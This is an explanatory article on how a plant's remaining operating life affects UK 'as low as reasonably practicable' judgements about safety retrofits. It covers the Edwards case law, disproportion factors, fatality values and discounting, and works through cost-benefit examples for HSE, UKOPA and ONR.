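# Remaining operating life and life extension in judging whether a safety retrofit is reasonably practicable

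## The legal test and the meanings of plant life

In British health and safety law, the remaining operating life of a plant helps determine whether its operator has to fit a new safety measure. The law requires the dutyholder, the person or company running a hazardous activity, to keep reducing the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. It seldom sets the required level of safety as a number. A retrofit, a safety measure added to an existing plant, protects people only while the plant keeps running. A new fire wall on an oil platform gives twenty years of protection if the platform has twenty years left, but only two if it closes in two years, for about the same money. Operators of old plants can therefore argue against retrofitting, and regulators have had to work out when to accept that argument.

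The main statute is the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. The most relevant regulators are the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which covers sites such as chemical works and offshore oil and gas installations, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The Act's phrase is "so far as is reasonably practicable", but engineers and inspectors mostly say "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In the principles it published for its inspectors in 2001, HSE applies the same tests to both phrases but warns that court papers must use the term in the relevant legislation. *Ways of Working* (2025), UK government guidance for the nuclear sector, also treats them as interchangeable for practical purposes. The rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), keeps ALARP out of its guidance because the Act does not contain the term. The difference is one of wording, so ALARP stands for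 both phrases from here on.

### Edwards v National Coal Board

Parliament did not define "reasonably practicable" in the 1974 Act, and the courts have added little since, as SHP's *Legislation and proportionality*, an article for safety professionals, complains. The working definition comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment on the death of a Mr Edwards, who was killed when an unsupported section of a travelling road, a passage in a coal mine, gave way. According to *So Far as is Reasonably Practicable*, a text published by Taylor & Francis, only about half the length of that road had proper support. The National Coal Board, which ran the mine, argued that shoring up every road in every mine in the country would be prohibitively expensive. The national cost was irrelevant, because the court had to consider whether the Board could reasonably have secured the roof and sides of a road in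 a mine.

Under the Coal Mines Act 1911, then in force, a mine owner had an absolute duty to secure travelling roads against falls from the roof and sides, as CASCAIDr's case note on *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains. An owner who failed in this duty could escape civil liability only by proving that preventing the failure had not been reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith said that "reasonably practicable" is "a narrower term than 'physically possible'" and requires the owner to weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner has discharged the duty if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, but not if it is merely larger. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost should count for less as the risk grows.

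ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the guide that nuclear inspectors use, makes dutyholders responsible for explaining why they should not do more to reduce risk. An operator who wants to rely on an early closing date therefore has to provide evidence for it, and inspectors do not have to prove that the plant will run longer.

HSE counts as sacrifice the cost of installing, operating and maintaining the measure, and any output lost because a machine runs less efficiently with a new guard on it. Temporary shutdown costs count too, although HSE expects operators to keep them down by doing the work during planned maintenance. Fitting a valve may therefore be reasonable during a planned shutdown even if stopping the plant just to fit it would not be. If the measure also saves the operator money, the saving comes off the cost. The operator must weigh the sacrifice against the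 reduction in risk to workers and the public, assessed across the whole system. HSE warns against looking at hazards one by one or "in a slice of time".

HSE disregards the dutyholder's size and finances and the financial viability of the particular project, so that all operators face the same standard. This rule affects the remaining-life argument because old plants often close when they have stopped making money. An operator in that position may feel that it cannot afford the upgrade, but that is no defence. It can argue instead that the plant will close soon, so the upgrade would protect people only briefly. Poor finances therefore affect the computation only through the closing date.

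HSE has never set a formula for when a measure's cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, though it thinks the acceptable ratio of cost to benefit (the disproportion factor) should rise with the risk. Multiplying this factor by the safety benefit gives a spending limit, and the law requires a measure if it costs less than this limit.

### Tolerability and relevant good practice

Regulators sort risks into three regions to decide where to focus their effort. HSE published the scheme in 1988 and set it out again in its 2001 document *Reducing risks, protecting people*. In ONR's account, a risk is *unacceptable* when it is too high even for people who put up with dangerous work such as mining or offshore fishing. It is *broadly acceptable* when it resembles the risks that most people run every day, such as crossing the road or taking a train. In the *tolerable* region between the two,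 society lives with a risk to gain some benefit. ONR turns these regions into nine numerical targets for nuclear plant. Each target has a Basic Safety Level, above which the risk is unacceptable, and a Basic Safety Objective, below which it is broadly acceptable.

ONR holds that the ALARP duty applies to a risk of any size, not only to risks in the middle region. The region affects only how strongly the regulator presses for action. If an operator has done everything reasonably practicable and the risk is still unacceptable, ONR expects urgent action. An operator with a broadly acceptable risk can still be in breach if it has not made a cheap improvement, though ONR will usually not pursue it.

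Most cases are decided by comparing the plant with relevant good practice, rather than by weighing risk against cost directly as Asquith described. Good practice here means the set of controls that regulators accept as normally enough to satisfy the duty in a given situation. HSE reckoned that this comparison probably accounts for the majority of its judgements. Whoever drew up the good practice is assumed to have weighed the risks and costs already, so a dutyholder who adopts it need not do so again. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases and the use of good practice* (2003) lists the sources of good practice. Approved Codes of Practice have a special legal status. A court will find against a defendant who ignored the relevant provisions of one, unless the defendant can show compliance with the law in some other way. The sources below them are HSE's own guidance, standards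 from bodies such as the British Standards Institution, guidance that an industry has agreed, and sometimes unwritten but well-established practice.

Relevant good practice is a regulators' concept with no basis in legislation, so a dutyholder may do something different and show that it works as well. It is distinct from best practice, which ONR describes as beyond what the law requires. HSE also warns that a whole industry can share a practice that fails the test, so common practice is not necessarily good practice. Where the consequences of an accident could be very large, or the plant is unusual, meeting good practice may not be enough, and the operator must consider what else would reduce the risk.

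Good practice also changes as technology improves, controls get cheaper, and people learn more about a hazard. A plant that met every standard when it opened can later fall short of current standards even if no one has altered it, which is why the question of retrofits arises.

### Why an old plant may keep a lower standard

HSE expects new plant to meet current good practice as a starting point. For existing plant, it expects the operator to compare the plant with current good practice and close any gap so far as is reasonably practicable. New and existing plant face the same legal test, but they can end up with different equipment because the quantities being weighed differ.

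HSE names four factors that can make what is reasonably practicable for an existing plant differ from what is reasonably practicable for a new one. Fitting the measure to an existing plant may be barely practicable, it may cost more than designing it in, and the installation work may itself be dangerous, which counts against the measure. The fourth factor is the existing plant's projected lifetime. For example, a blast wall between the process equipment and the living quarters of a new offshore platform requires some extra steel in the design. On a working platform, the operator has to find space and spare load capacity for the wall, fly in additional people, and have them weld close to pipework full of hydrocarbons. If the platform then shuts three years later, the wall has given only three years of protection.

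Old plant has no general exemption. When a standards body raises a standard, HSE wants the operator to examine the existing plant and bring it up to the new standard if that is reasonably practicable. If the full measure is not reasonably practicable, the operator has to look for a partial or alternative one. On our platform, the operator might improve gas detection or have fewer people sleep next to the process area instead of building the blast wall.

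A short remaining life is also a stronger argument against adding a safety measure than for removing an existing one. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a circular for inspectors in its major-hazards directorate, described relaxing existing controls as exceptional. Its examples were new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than previously thought and a significant drop in the number of people at risk. The list was not exhaustive, but it did not include an approaching closure date.

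### Where the guidance stands in October 2026

Much of the HSE material above is now historical. HSE (2025) announced a review of its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, which date from 2001 with minor changes in 2003, and referred readers to the National Archives for the old versions. It did the same with *Reducing risks, protecting people*, but said it did not intend to change the principles of the tolerability framework. HSE has since repeated, on a page describing its regulatory approach, that it still relies on the unchanged framework, but that page does not set out the ALARP test. HSE has also withdrawn the circular on ALARP decisions. No replacement guidelines seem to have appeared.

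HSE's plainest statement that projected lifetime can matter is in an archived document. This probably matters less than it sounds, because HSE wrote the guidelines as its reading of court decisions, and archiving them does not change the case law. But offshore operators and inspectors have no current HSE text to cite when they disagree about a platform's last few years.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) reissued its guide on ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) in October 2025 and does not plan to review it again until January 2029. ONR says the revision shortened the text without changing its meaning. In the guide, ONR still tells inspectors to consider a facility's age and future use, and says it may accept arguments based on a short remaining life under certain conditions.

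The larger uncertainty concerns gross disproportion itself. Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*, a law firm's commentary, reports that a judge in the later case of *Baker v Quantum* called the test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording", since the statute requires only that the employer do all that is reasonably practicable. In 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, an independent review led by John Fingleton, proposed secondary legislation under the 1974 Act to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate to the risk. The Taskforce also asked for the government to define the tolerability of risk, rather than individual regulators as now, according to the summary of its findings, the UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025).

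Ministers accepted the programme, and the UK government promised in a March 2026 press release, *Overhaul of nuclear system to speed up building and cut costs*, to complete all the reforms by the end of 2027. At the end of September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations, with some clarifications on risk definitions more than 90 days late. The regulators have acted on the parts within their own power. ONR and the Environment Agency have told ministers which changes they have made or intend to make, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). ONR has published a policy on relevant good practice and consulted on new Safety Assessment Principles, which contain its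 numerical targets. The final version is due in December 2026, according to the notice reposted by nuclear-news as *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for future UK nuclear* (2026).

If plain proportionality replaced gross disproportion, the most that operators could be required to spend for a given safety benefit would presumably fall. They could then refuse a retrofit when a plant has more years left to run than the current test allows.

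### Four meanings of "life"

HSE has several reasons for expecting less of an old plant, and projected lifetime is the hardest for an inspector to check. Engineers can price the retrofit and judge the dangers of the welding by looking at the plant, but the lifetime is a forecast by the operator, who can also influence whether it comes true. Checking is harder still because people use "life" to mean at least four different things.

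*Design life* is the period for which the designers specified that a plant or component would perform. It rests on assumptions about loads, temperatures, corrosion and use. Reaching the end of that period does not itself cause failure, but the original calculation no longer applies, and anyone who wants to keep operating the plant or component needs a new one.

*Technical remaining life* is the time until the plant can no longer perform its function safely. Three mechanisms commonly determine it, and each has a different kind of estimate.

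Fatigue is the growth of cracks under repeated loading. Engineers often count it with a sum known as Miner's rule:

D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + …

Here n₁ is the number of load cycles that a joint has undergone at one level of stress, and N₁ is the number that would break it at that level. The joint reaches its limit when D reaches 1. Suppose the designers assumed that a joint would use up 0.04 of its capacity every year, which gives a design life of 25 years, but records of the actual waves and loads show that it has used only 0.025 a year. After 25 years D is 0.625, and at the same rate the remaining 0.375 would last another 15 years, ignoring the safety margins that design codes add. If the records had instead shown 0.05 a year, the joint would have reached its limit after 20 years, five years before the end of its design life.

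Remaining life is simpler to estimate for corrosion. It is the measured wall thickness minus the minimum safe thickness, divided by the thickness lost each year. A vessel with a 9.6 mm wall, a minimum safe thickness of 8.4 mm and a loss of 0.2 mm a year has six years left.

Obsolescence has little to do with wear. A control system that still works perfectly may become obsolete when the manufacturer stops making spare parts for it or the last technician who understands it retires.

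The engineering firm Jacobs' report for ONR, *Beyond Design Life Expectations Phase 2 Technical Report* (2020), recommends the kind of recalculation in the fatigue example. Where safety margins are not large, Jacobs considers it reasonable to use more advanced methods that draw on loads and cycles from the plant's operating history. Jacobs also found that other high-hazard industries have fuller guidance on obsolescence than the nuclear industry does.

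*Economic life* ends when the plant stops earning more than it costs to run. It depends on prices, taxes and production rates, so it can lengthen or shorten by years even if the plant itself does not change.

The *declared end date* is the closing date that the operator announces or assumes. The operator chooses this date and can change it later unless something outside its control fixes it.

A hypothetical platform shows how much these can differ. It began production in 1995 with a design life of 25 years. Its steel legs have the fatigue history just described, with the lower rate of damage. One of its pressure vessels has the six years of remaining wall life calculated above, and the maker of its control system will end support in 2029. In 2026 an inspector asks the operator to consider a retrofit.

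| Meaning of "life" | What sets it on this platform | End date | Years of protection from a retrofit fitted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design life | The 1995 specification | 2020 | None |
| Technical remaining life | Fatigue in the steel legs | 2035 | 9 |
| Economic life | Income from the field falls below running costs | 2031 | 5 |
| Declared end date | The operator's announcement | 2030 | 4 |

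The vessel and the control system are not in the table because the operator can replace them. Their dates, 2032 and 2029, are when the operator will have to spend money. But replacing the legs would more or less mean building a new platform, so they set the technical limit for the whole platform.

Design life is useless for the decision because it ran out six years ago and people are still working on board. The operator will prefer the declared date, which gives the smallest benefit. But if the oil price rises, the field stays profitable until 2034, and the operator moves its closing date to match, the retrofit would have protected people for eight years, twice what the operator counted when it turned the measure down. The safety benefit depends on the *remaining life* in the strict sense, the time from the decision until the plant actually stops, and in 2026 nobody knows that figure. Regulators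 are therefore wary of a declared date and look for a *binding end date*, which the operator cannot move.

### Ageing is about condition

Age in years is a poor guide to a plant's remaining life. In the engineering sense, ageing means deterioration in the condition of equipment, or in people's ability to maintain it, that makes failure more likely. It usually increases with time, but not at a fixed rate. A ten-year-old pipe whose coating has failed may have aged more than a thirty-year-old pipe that its operator has inspected and repainted on schedule. Two identical joints with the same design life will deteriorate at different rates if one is in sheltered water and the other in a rough sea. To find out how far a plant has aged, its operator has to measure wall thickness, look for cracks and keep records. Without those records, the operator cannot say much about the plant's condition, even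 if the plant is young.

Ageing also weakens the argument that a retrofit does less good when a plant has few years left. Plants with short remaining lives are mostly old, and ONR notes that ageing facilities may have eroded safety margins or a higher residual risk than modern ones. Each remaining year may then be more dangerous than the one before, and a safeguard that works in such a year prevents more harm. On the invented platform, the vessel wall gets thinner every year up to 2030. An operator who multiplies four years by the risk that the designers calculated in 1995 has probably understated the retrofit's benefit.

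## How remaining life changes the cost-benefit calculation

Remaining life enters the ALARP calculation through the safety benefit, which is the harm that a retrofit prevents in a year times the number of years the plant has left. The spending limit is therefore:

spending limit = disproportion factor × annual harm avoided × remaining life

The annual harm avoided is the drop in the yearly chance of an accident times the harm the accident would do, in pounds. A safeguard that cuts the chance of a £10 million accident from 3 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 10,000 avoids £2,000 of harm a year. With a factor of 5, the spending limit is £200,000 if the plant has twenty years left and £40,000 if it has four. If the safeguard costs £100,000, the operator would have to install it in the first case but could refuse in the second.

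The sum matters mainly for retrofits that relevant good practice does not clearly call for, and regulators restrict what it may justify.

### The disproportion factor

The usual disproportion factors date from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s. According to ONR, John Locke, a former Director General of HSE, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested about 2 where the risk is low and around 10 where it is higher. HSE reports that its nuclear directorate used these factors as a starting point and that its major-hazards directorate used similar rules of thumb. They have never been more than that, because the courts have not said what makes a disproportion gross.

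Later guidance mostly keeps to the same range. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn document on sites that store large quantities of dangerous chemicals, set the minimum factor at 1, since anything lower would be biased against safety. It mentioned 10 as a suggested upper value but said it was "still unclear" how the factor should rise between the two. *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), from the UK Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association (UKOPA), recommends a single value of 10 to any member company that has not already set its own. It also describes the Irish rule, under which the factor must be at least 2 and an operator needs a robust justification for anything below 10.

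A short remaining life does not justify a lower factor, even though it reduces the total risk. The factor depends on how high the risk is while people are exposed to it and on how bad an accident would be. HSE's limits for individual risk are yearly figures. UKOPA quotes the upper limits as a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. Someone working at a plant that closes in two years runs the same risk this year as someone at an identical plant that closes in twenty, and an explosion would kill as many people at either. The last term of the formula already accounts for the shorter exposure.

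Lowering the disproportion factor as well would count the early closure twice. Cutting the remaining life from 25 years to 5 divides the spending limit by five. If the operator also cuts the factor from 10 to 2, the limit falls to one twenty-fifth of its original value.

### The value of preventing a fatality

To express harm in pounds, an analyst needs a value of preventing a fatality. This value applies to small reductions in risk spread over many people. If a measure cuts the yearly chance of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people, it prevents one statistical death a year, although nobody can identify the person saved.

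In 2001 HSE valued preventing a fatality at about £1 million, a figure taken from the appraisal of road schemes. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives £1,336,800 in 2003 prices, and double that for deaths from cancer. By 2008 the figure was about £1.65 million. In its January 2026 guide, UKOPA raises the 2001 figure in line with retail prices to about £2.5 million and tells operators to treat this as a minimum. Coverdale's *HM Treasury Green Book Cost-Benefit Analysis Primitives* (2026), a manual for appraisal software, gives a lower value of £2.153 million for 2024, which it attributes to the Department for Transport. The current value is therefore above £2 million, and operators who start from different official figures will differ by about a sixth.

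### HSE's worked example

The checklist gives the example of a chemical plant with a process that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding each year. An explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. The plant has an estimated 25 years left to run, and HSE asks how much the company could reasonably spend to eliminate the risk.

| Harm | Number of people | Value each (2003) | Expected harm per year | Over 25 years |
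|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | £1,336,800 | £267.36 | £6,684.00 |
| Permanent injuries | 40 | £207,200 | £82.88 | £2,072.00 |
| Serious injuries | 100 | £20,500 | £20.50 | £512.50 |
| Slight injuries | 200 | £300 | £0.60 | £15.00 |
| Total | | | £371.34 | £9,283.50 |

HSE calculates the benefit as £9,283, which is correct except that it omits fifty pence. It then says that a disproportion factor above 10 is unlikely, which puts the spending limit at about £93,000. A company that wanted to use a smaller factor would have to justify it.

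The limit is low for an accident that would kill 20 people. The harm from the explosion is valued at £37 million, but with a 1 in 100,000 chance of it happening each year, the expected harm is only £371 a year. Multiplying this by 10 means each year of remaining life adds £3,713 to what the company must be prepared to spend.

Take a measure that would remove the explosion risk and costs £60,000. The outcome depends on how long the plant will run:

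| Remaining life | Safety benefit | Spending limit at a factor of 10 | Cost of the £60,000 measure divided by its benefit | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | £9,283 | £92,800 | 6.5 | Yes |
| 10 years | £3,713 | £37,100 | 16.2 | No |
| 5 years | £1,857 | £18,600 | 32.3 | No |
| 2 years | £743 | £7,400 | 80.8 | No |

The measure passes if the plant has at least about 16 years left (£60,000 divided by £3,713 a year). If it only halved the risk, each year would be worth half as much and the plant would need about 32 years, so the company could refuse the measure even at the start of the plant's 25-year life.

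These values date from 2003, so comparing them with a 2026 quotation will understate the benefit. Using UKOPA's £2.5 million for a fatality and leaving the injury values unchanged raises the yearly contribution to the limit from £3,713 to £6,040. A measure quoted at £60,000 today would then need about 10 years of remaining life, instead of 16, to fall within the limit.

### Costs that recur every year

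The remaining-life argument counts only against upfront costs. If a cost stops when the plant stops, a shorter life reduces the cost and the benefit by the same proportion.

UKOPA's guide illustrates this with a pair of examples that use invented figures. The operator of a pipeline through a suburb is considering two ways to reduce the risk. It could have technicians patrol the route more often, for £2,700 a year, or lay 100 metres of protective slabs over the pipe, for £125,000. UKOPA spreads the price of the slabs over an expected future life of 40 years, its usual assumption for a pipeline when there is no better estimate, which makes £3,125 a year. The cost is 4.1 times the benefit for the patrols and 3.4 times for the slabs. Both ratios are well below 10, so the pipeline is not ALARP as it stands.

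If the pipeline will close in five years, the slabs cost £25,000 for each year of use, or about 27 times the benefit, so the operator can refuse them. It can refuse them whenever the remaining life is below about 14 years. The patrols still cost 4.1 times the benefit, regardless of the pipeline's remaining life.

The same reasoning applies to anything the operator can hire. In HSE's example, the company would have to accept a rented system that removed the explosion risk for less than £3,713 a year, however soon the plant was due to close. An operator that rejects a £60,000 purchase because the plant has a short remaining life therefore still has to consider hired equipment, extra inspections and changes in staffing.

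### Discounting

HSE's example gives a death avoided in 25 years the same value as one avoided this year. Analysts usually discount, giving less weight to costs and benefits the later they arrive. HSE permits this, but operators may discount future safety benefits by at most 1.5% a year and must discount future costs and savings by at least 3.5% a year. Both figures are from 2003.

The difference comes from rising incomes. When HSE wrote its guidance, the Treasury's discount rate was 3.5% for both costs and benefits. HSE reasoned that people value safety more as they get richer, so the value of preventing a fatality should rise with income per head, which was then forecast to grow by about 2% a year. Subtracting that growth from the 3.5% rate leaves a net discount rate of about 1.5% a year for safety benefits.

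Discounting benefits at 1.5% lowers the spending limit in HSE's example from £92,800 to £76,900 with 25 years left, a fall of 17%. With five years left, the limit falls only from £18,600 to £17,800. The £60,000 measure needs nearly 19 years of remaining life to be justified. If the company could discount benefits at 3.5%, it would need 24 years and would barely pass at a new plant, so HSE's cap on the rate matters for long-lived plant. For a plant near closure, the choice of rate makes very little difference, and arguing about it is probably not worth an inspector's time.

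According to Coverdale, the Treasury changed its discount rates on 28 October 2026, adopting 3% for the first 30 years and withdrawing a separate 1.5% rate for health effects. HSE's method could still give about the same answer, because the new formula implies that income per head will grow by 1.5% a year. If the value of preventing a fatality grows with it, the effective rate is again about 1.5%. If operators instead had to discount a constant value at 3%, the £60,000 measure would need 22 years of remaining operating life.

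### Time lost to installation

A retrofit provides no protection until it is in operation. If the company in HSE's example needs 18 months to design, buy and fit the measure, a plant with five years left gets three and a half years of protection, and the spending limit falls from £18,600 to £13,000. With two years left, the plant gets six months of protection and the limit is under £2,000. With 25 years left, the delay makes little difference to the limit.

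The installation work carries the same risk however long the plant will keep running. Suppose welding near the process adds a one-off 1 in 50,000 chance of an explosion, equal to the plant's normal risk over two years. A company whose plant has 25 years left accepts that risk to gain 25 years of protection. If the plant has only two years left, the retrofit does as much harm as good, and the company should not fit it however low the price.

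Slow installation is also a reason to look for a faster option. ONR wants operators to consider how long each option takes, and notes that a simple, quick option can bring an early benefit while a fuller one follows. At a plant with three years left to run, the quick option may be the only one worth installing.

### Failure rates that rise with age

The formula multiplies one year's benefit by the number of years, so it assumes that the benefit is the same every year. HSE's guidance says that yearly benefits are "more likely to be fairly constant". This assumption is reasonable for a plant in good condition but poor for one whose walls are thinning.

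A rate that rises by 7% a year doubles in about ten years. If the chance of explosion in HSE's example starts at 1 in 100,000 and rises at that pace, the limit with ten years left rises from £37,100 to £51,300, and the £60,000 measure passes with 11 years left instead of 16. With five years left, the limit rises only to £21,400 because the rate has less time to increase.

Near the end of a plant's life, how far it has already deteriorated matters more than further deterioration. After 16 years of 7% annual growth, the chance of an explosion would be about 3 in 100,000. With five years left, the limit is £55,700 if the chance then stays level and £64,100 if it keeps rising. In the second case, the operator has to fit the £60,000 measure. An operator using the original 1 in 100,000 would have put the limit at £18,600 and rejected the measure.

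A higher yearly risk may also justify a higher disproportion factor, unless the factor is already at the top of its range. Deterioration raises the danger to people in each year, whereas a closing date does not, so raising the factor as well is not double counting.

An operator or inspector can claim that ageing increases a retrofit's benefit only if the retrofit protects against the failures that ageing makes more likely. A blast wall protects people from an explosion whether corrosion or a control error caused it, so its benefit grows as the pipework corrodes. An alarm that stops operators from overfilling a tank does not protect against corrosion, so its benefit stays the same.

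### What counts as a cost

HSE counts only money that the operator cannot get back, so a gas detector that the operator can sell or move to another site counts as costing less than its purchase price. The checklist does not mention resale, but the rule plainly covers it. Resale matters most where the plant closes while the equipment still has years of use left.

Resale value alone is rarely enough for an expensive measure to pass the cost-benefit test. With five years left, the £60,000 measure would pass only if the company expected to sell the equipment for about £50,000 at the end, after discounting at HSE's rates. A skid-mounted unit might keep that much of its value, but steelwork welded into the structure is worth only its scrap price, and the company can't recover the labour cost of fitting it.

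An operator must subtract a measure's savings from its cost, including the damage it prevents. If the plant in HSE's example would cost £100 million to rebuild, removing a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of explosion saves £1,000 a year, or £25,000 over 25 years. The £60,000 measure then has a net cost of £35,000, less than four times its safety benefit. An operator about to close a plant would probably not rebuild it, so it would lose only the income from the remaining years and has much less to subtract. HSE makes an exception for plant that serves a safety purpose, such as a unit that treats hazardous waste. The operator of such plant may need to count avoided rebuilding costs as a benefit and multiply them by the disproportion factor.

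Lost production can outweigh every other cost, and in this respect a short remaining life sometimes strengthens the case for the retrofit. HSE distinguishes output that the operator loses permanently from output that it postpones, such as oil that stays in the field during work on the platform. For postponed output, the operator may count the interest on the delayed income, its running costs during the work and any increase in running costs at the end of the field's life, but not the value of the oil.

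Suppose the work delays the production of £1 million of oil until the end of the field's life. The delay costs less when the end is nearer, because the operator gets its money sooner. At a discount rate of 3.5% a year, it costs about £497,000 if the end is 20 years off, £158,000 if it is five years off and £66,000 if it is two.

This applies only if the platform runs until the oil is no longer worth producing. If something outside the operator's control ends production on a fixed date, the output lost during the shutdown is never recovered and the full £1 million counts. An operator that claims the full loss is therefore assuming that the end date cannot move even by the length of the shutdown, and it should be able to show an inspector what fixes that date.

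ONR allows operators to count only the extra days as a cost when work extends a planned shutdown. A plant with two years left may have only one planned shutdown remaining, or none, so delaying the decision can raise the operator's costs.

### An uncertain closing date

HSE expects operators to test how far the result depends on their assumptions, particularly when they use the calculation to reject a measure. For HSE's example, changing one assumption at a time gives the following:

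| Assumption | Spending limit with 5 years left | Remaining life at which the £60,000 measure passes |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's original figures | £18,600 | 16.2 years |
| Disproportion factor of 3 | £5,600 | 53.9 years |
| Benefits discounted at 1.5% | £17,800 | 18.6 years |
| Installation takes 18 months | £13,000 | 17.7 years |
| Chance of explosion rises 7% a year | £21,400 | 11.2 years |
| Fatality value of £2.5 million | £30,200 | 9.9 years |
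| Chance of explosion is already 3 in 100,000 | £55,700 | 5.4 years |

The accident rate and the disproportion factor affect the answer most and are the least well-known inputs. HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more. If a measure's cost exceeds the limit by less than that factor, HSE does not find the case for refusing it compelling unless the operator has used the extreme value. With ten years left, the £60,000 measure costs 1.6 times the limit, so the operator has not justified refusing it. With five years left, it costs 3.2 times the limit, which is just enough to justify refusal.

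The closing date is uncertain too. In *The Green Book* (2026), the government's guide to appraising public spending, HM Treasury asks analysts to calculate switching values, the points at which a change in an assumption reverses the result. On HSE's original figures, the switching value for the £60,000 measure is a remaining life of 16 years. If an operator rejects the measure on the basis of a declared 15 years but closes after 18, it has rejected a measure that the law required.

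When several closing dates are possible, the analyst can weight each by its probability. In the basic formula, the spending limit is proportional to remaining life, so only the average remaining life matters. A plant equally likely to close after 5 or 15 years has the same limit as one certain to close after 10. If the failure rate is rising, however, uncertainty about the closing date increases the expected benefit for the same average life, because the risk is higher in the later years. With a 7% yearly rise, the limit is £51,300 for the plant certain to close after 10 years and £57,300 for the one equally likely to close after 5 or 15.

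A plant's closing date may well have more room to slip later than earlier. Suppose the operator declares ten years, and there is a 50% chance that the plant closes then, a 30% chance that it runs for 20 years and a 20% chance that it runs for 30. The most likely life is still ten years, which gives a limit of £37,100. But the average is 17 years, which raises the limit to £63,100, so the operator has to fit the measure after all. Discounting the benefits at 1.5% lowers the limit to £54,100, slightly below the measure's cost. By HSE's standard, a shortfall that small does not justify refusing to fit it.

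The probabilities in that example are made up, and a real operator will rarely have good ones. The Treasury's Green Book has a method for such cases, written for public projects, that would also work here. Analysts compare earlier forecasts with what happened and correct the new forecast by the average error. If an operator's previous plants closed on average four years later than announced, it would add four years to the ten it now declares, and its spending limit would rise from £37,100 to £52,000.

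## When a regulator accepts a short remaining life as a reason

An operator who refuses a retrofit because the plant is about to close is making an argument in four steps:

1. The plant will close soon.
2. The retrofit can therefore prevent little harm.
3. Its cost is therefore grossly disproportionate to its benefit.
4. The law therefore does not require it, and the plant can run without it until it closes.

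The nuclear regulator, ONR, lists its conditions for accepting this argument in Appendix 2 of its ALARP guide. ONR expects the remaining life to be short relative to the design life. The operator has to keep monitoring the plant, update its ALARP case with current data and standards, and keep the risk below the Basic Safety Levels. ONR may accept the argument if the plant's end of life is "irrevocably fixed (typically ≤10 years)". Meeting these conditions does not guarantee acceptance, because the guide uses the word "may".

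Suppose a nuclear power station has a building where the operator handles and stores used fuel. The building has a design life of 40 years, but the operator says it will close in four. An inspector suggests a fire-suppression system that costs £150,000 and would remove the risk of a serious fire. Each year of protection adds £20,000 to the spending limit, including the disproportion factor. The operator calculates a limit of £80,000 for the four years and refuses to install the system.

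### Whether the plant will close soon

Inspectors judge safety cases using ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014). Under these principles, they should accept a case based mainly on limited future life only if the longest time the plant could run is irrevocably fixed. An announced closing date or the operator's best guess is not enough. If a binding rule lets the fuel building run for between four and nine years, the inspector should assume nine years.

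If nothing fixes a plant's closing date, the inspector should assume it will run for at least ten more years, or longer if it has to. For example, a waste store that must stay open for 30 years until a disposal site is ready should be treated as having 30 years left, regardless of any closing date its operator has announced.

A remaining life of ten years raises the spending limit for the fuel building to £200,000, so the operator has to install the system. If it could bind itself to closing in four years, the limit would drop back to £80,000 and it could refuse. An operator that wants the option of running longer therefore has to pay for the safeguards that a longer run would justify.

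The ten-year minimum is hard on an operator who does close after four years, having spent £150,000 when the ordinary test would have required at most £80,000. It also treats a plan to close next year and a plan to close in nine years alike, as ten years of remaining life. But operators know their plans better than inspectors do, gain by understating the remaining life, and can change their plans after refusing the measure. Workers and neighbours bear the extra risk if an operator understates the remaining life, whereas the operator loses money if the inspector overstates it. A ten-year minimum therefore seems reasonable, particularly as an operator can avoid it by making the closure date binding.

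ONR does not explain why it chose ten years. The most likely origin is the periodic safety review, a full reassessment of the plant. The site licence requires these reviews. Operators usually carry one out every ten years, and each covers at least the next ten years.

ONR also gives no ratio for "short relative to design life". Four years remaining of a 40-year design life is clearly short. A test rig designed for 12 years with eight left would probably fail this condition, even with a binding date less than ten years away. The comparison is less clear for individual parts, because ONR uses "design life" for components as well as whole facilities. A pump designed to last ten years may be in a building designed to last 40. The building's design life is probably the better one to use, because replacing the pump does not end people's exposure to the hazard.

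The operator's record may also matter, because ONR considers compliance history and its confidence in the operator when it decides what action to take. An operator that has already moved a closing date will presumably face harder questions about the next one.

### How much harm remains to prevent

Even when the closure date is binding, the operator can undercount the harm that a retrofit would prevent. "Closure" usually means the end of production, but dangerous material can stay on the site for years afterwards. ONR expects operators to assess both short-term and longer-term risks over the whole period.

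Suppose the used fuel stays in our building for five years after the station closes, and a fire would do as much harm then as now. The fire-suppression system would protect people for nine years, the limit would be £180,000, and the operator would have to install it despite the binding closing date. A safeguard against reactor accidents, by contrast, would provide no benefit once the fuel was out of the reactor.

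ONR treats decommissioning similarly. Breaking into a sealed vessel to clean it out raises the risk for a while, but leaving the material there also has risks, and the operator must compare the two. ONR typically rejects arguments for delay that rely only on discounted future costs or on the short duration of a risk.

Deterioration can raise the yearly benefit of a retrofit, so the conditions about monitoring and current data keep an operator from relying on an outdated estimate of the risk. In its 2014 principles, ONR also wants monitoring to check that a period of higher risk lasts no longer than the safety case assumed.

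The same principles require an irrevocably fixed life to provide "a suitable margin of safety", a phrase ONR does not define there. The natural reading is that the plant should close well before it wears out, so an operator whose vital equipment will last four and a half years should not plan to run it for four.

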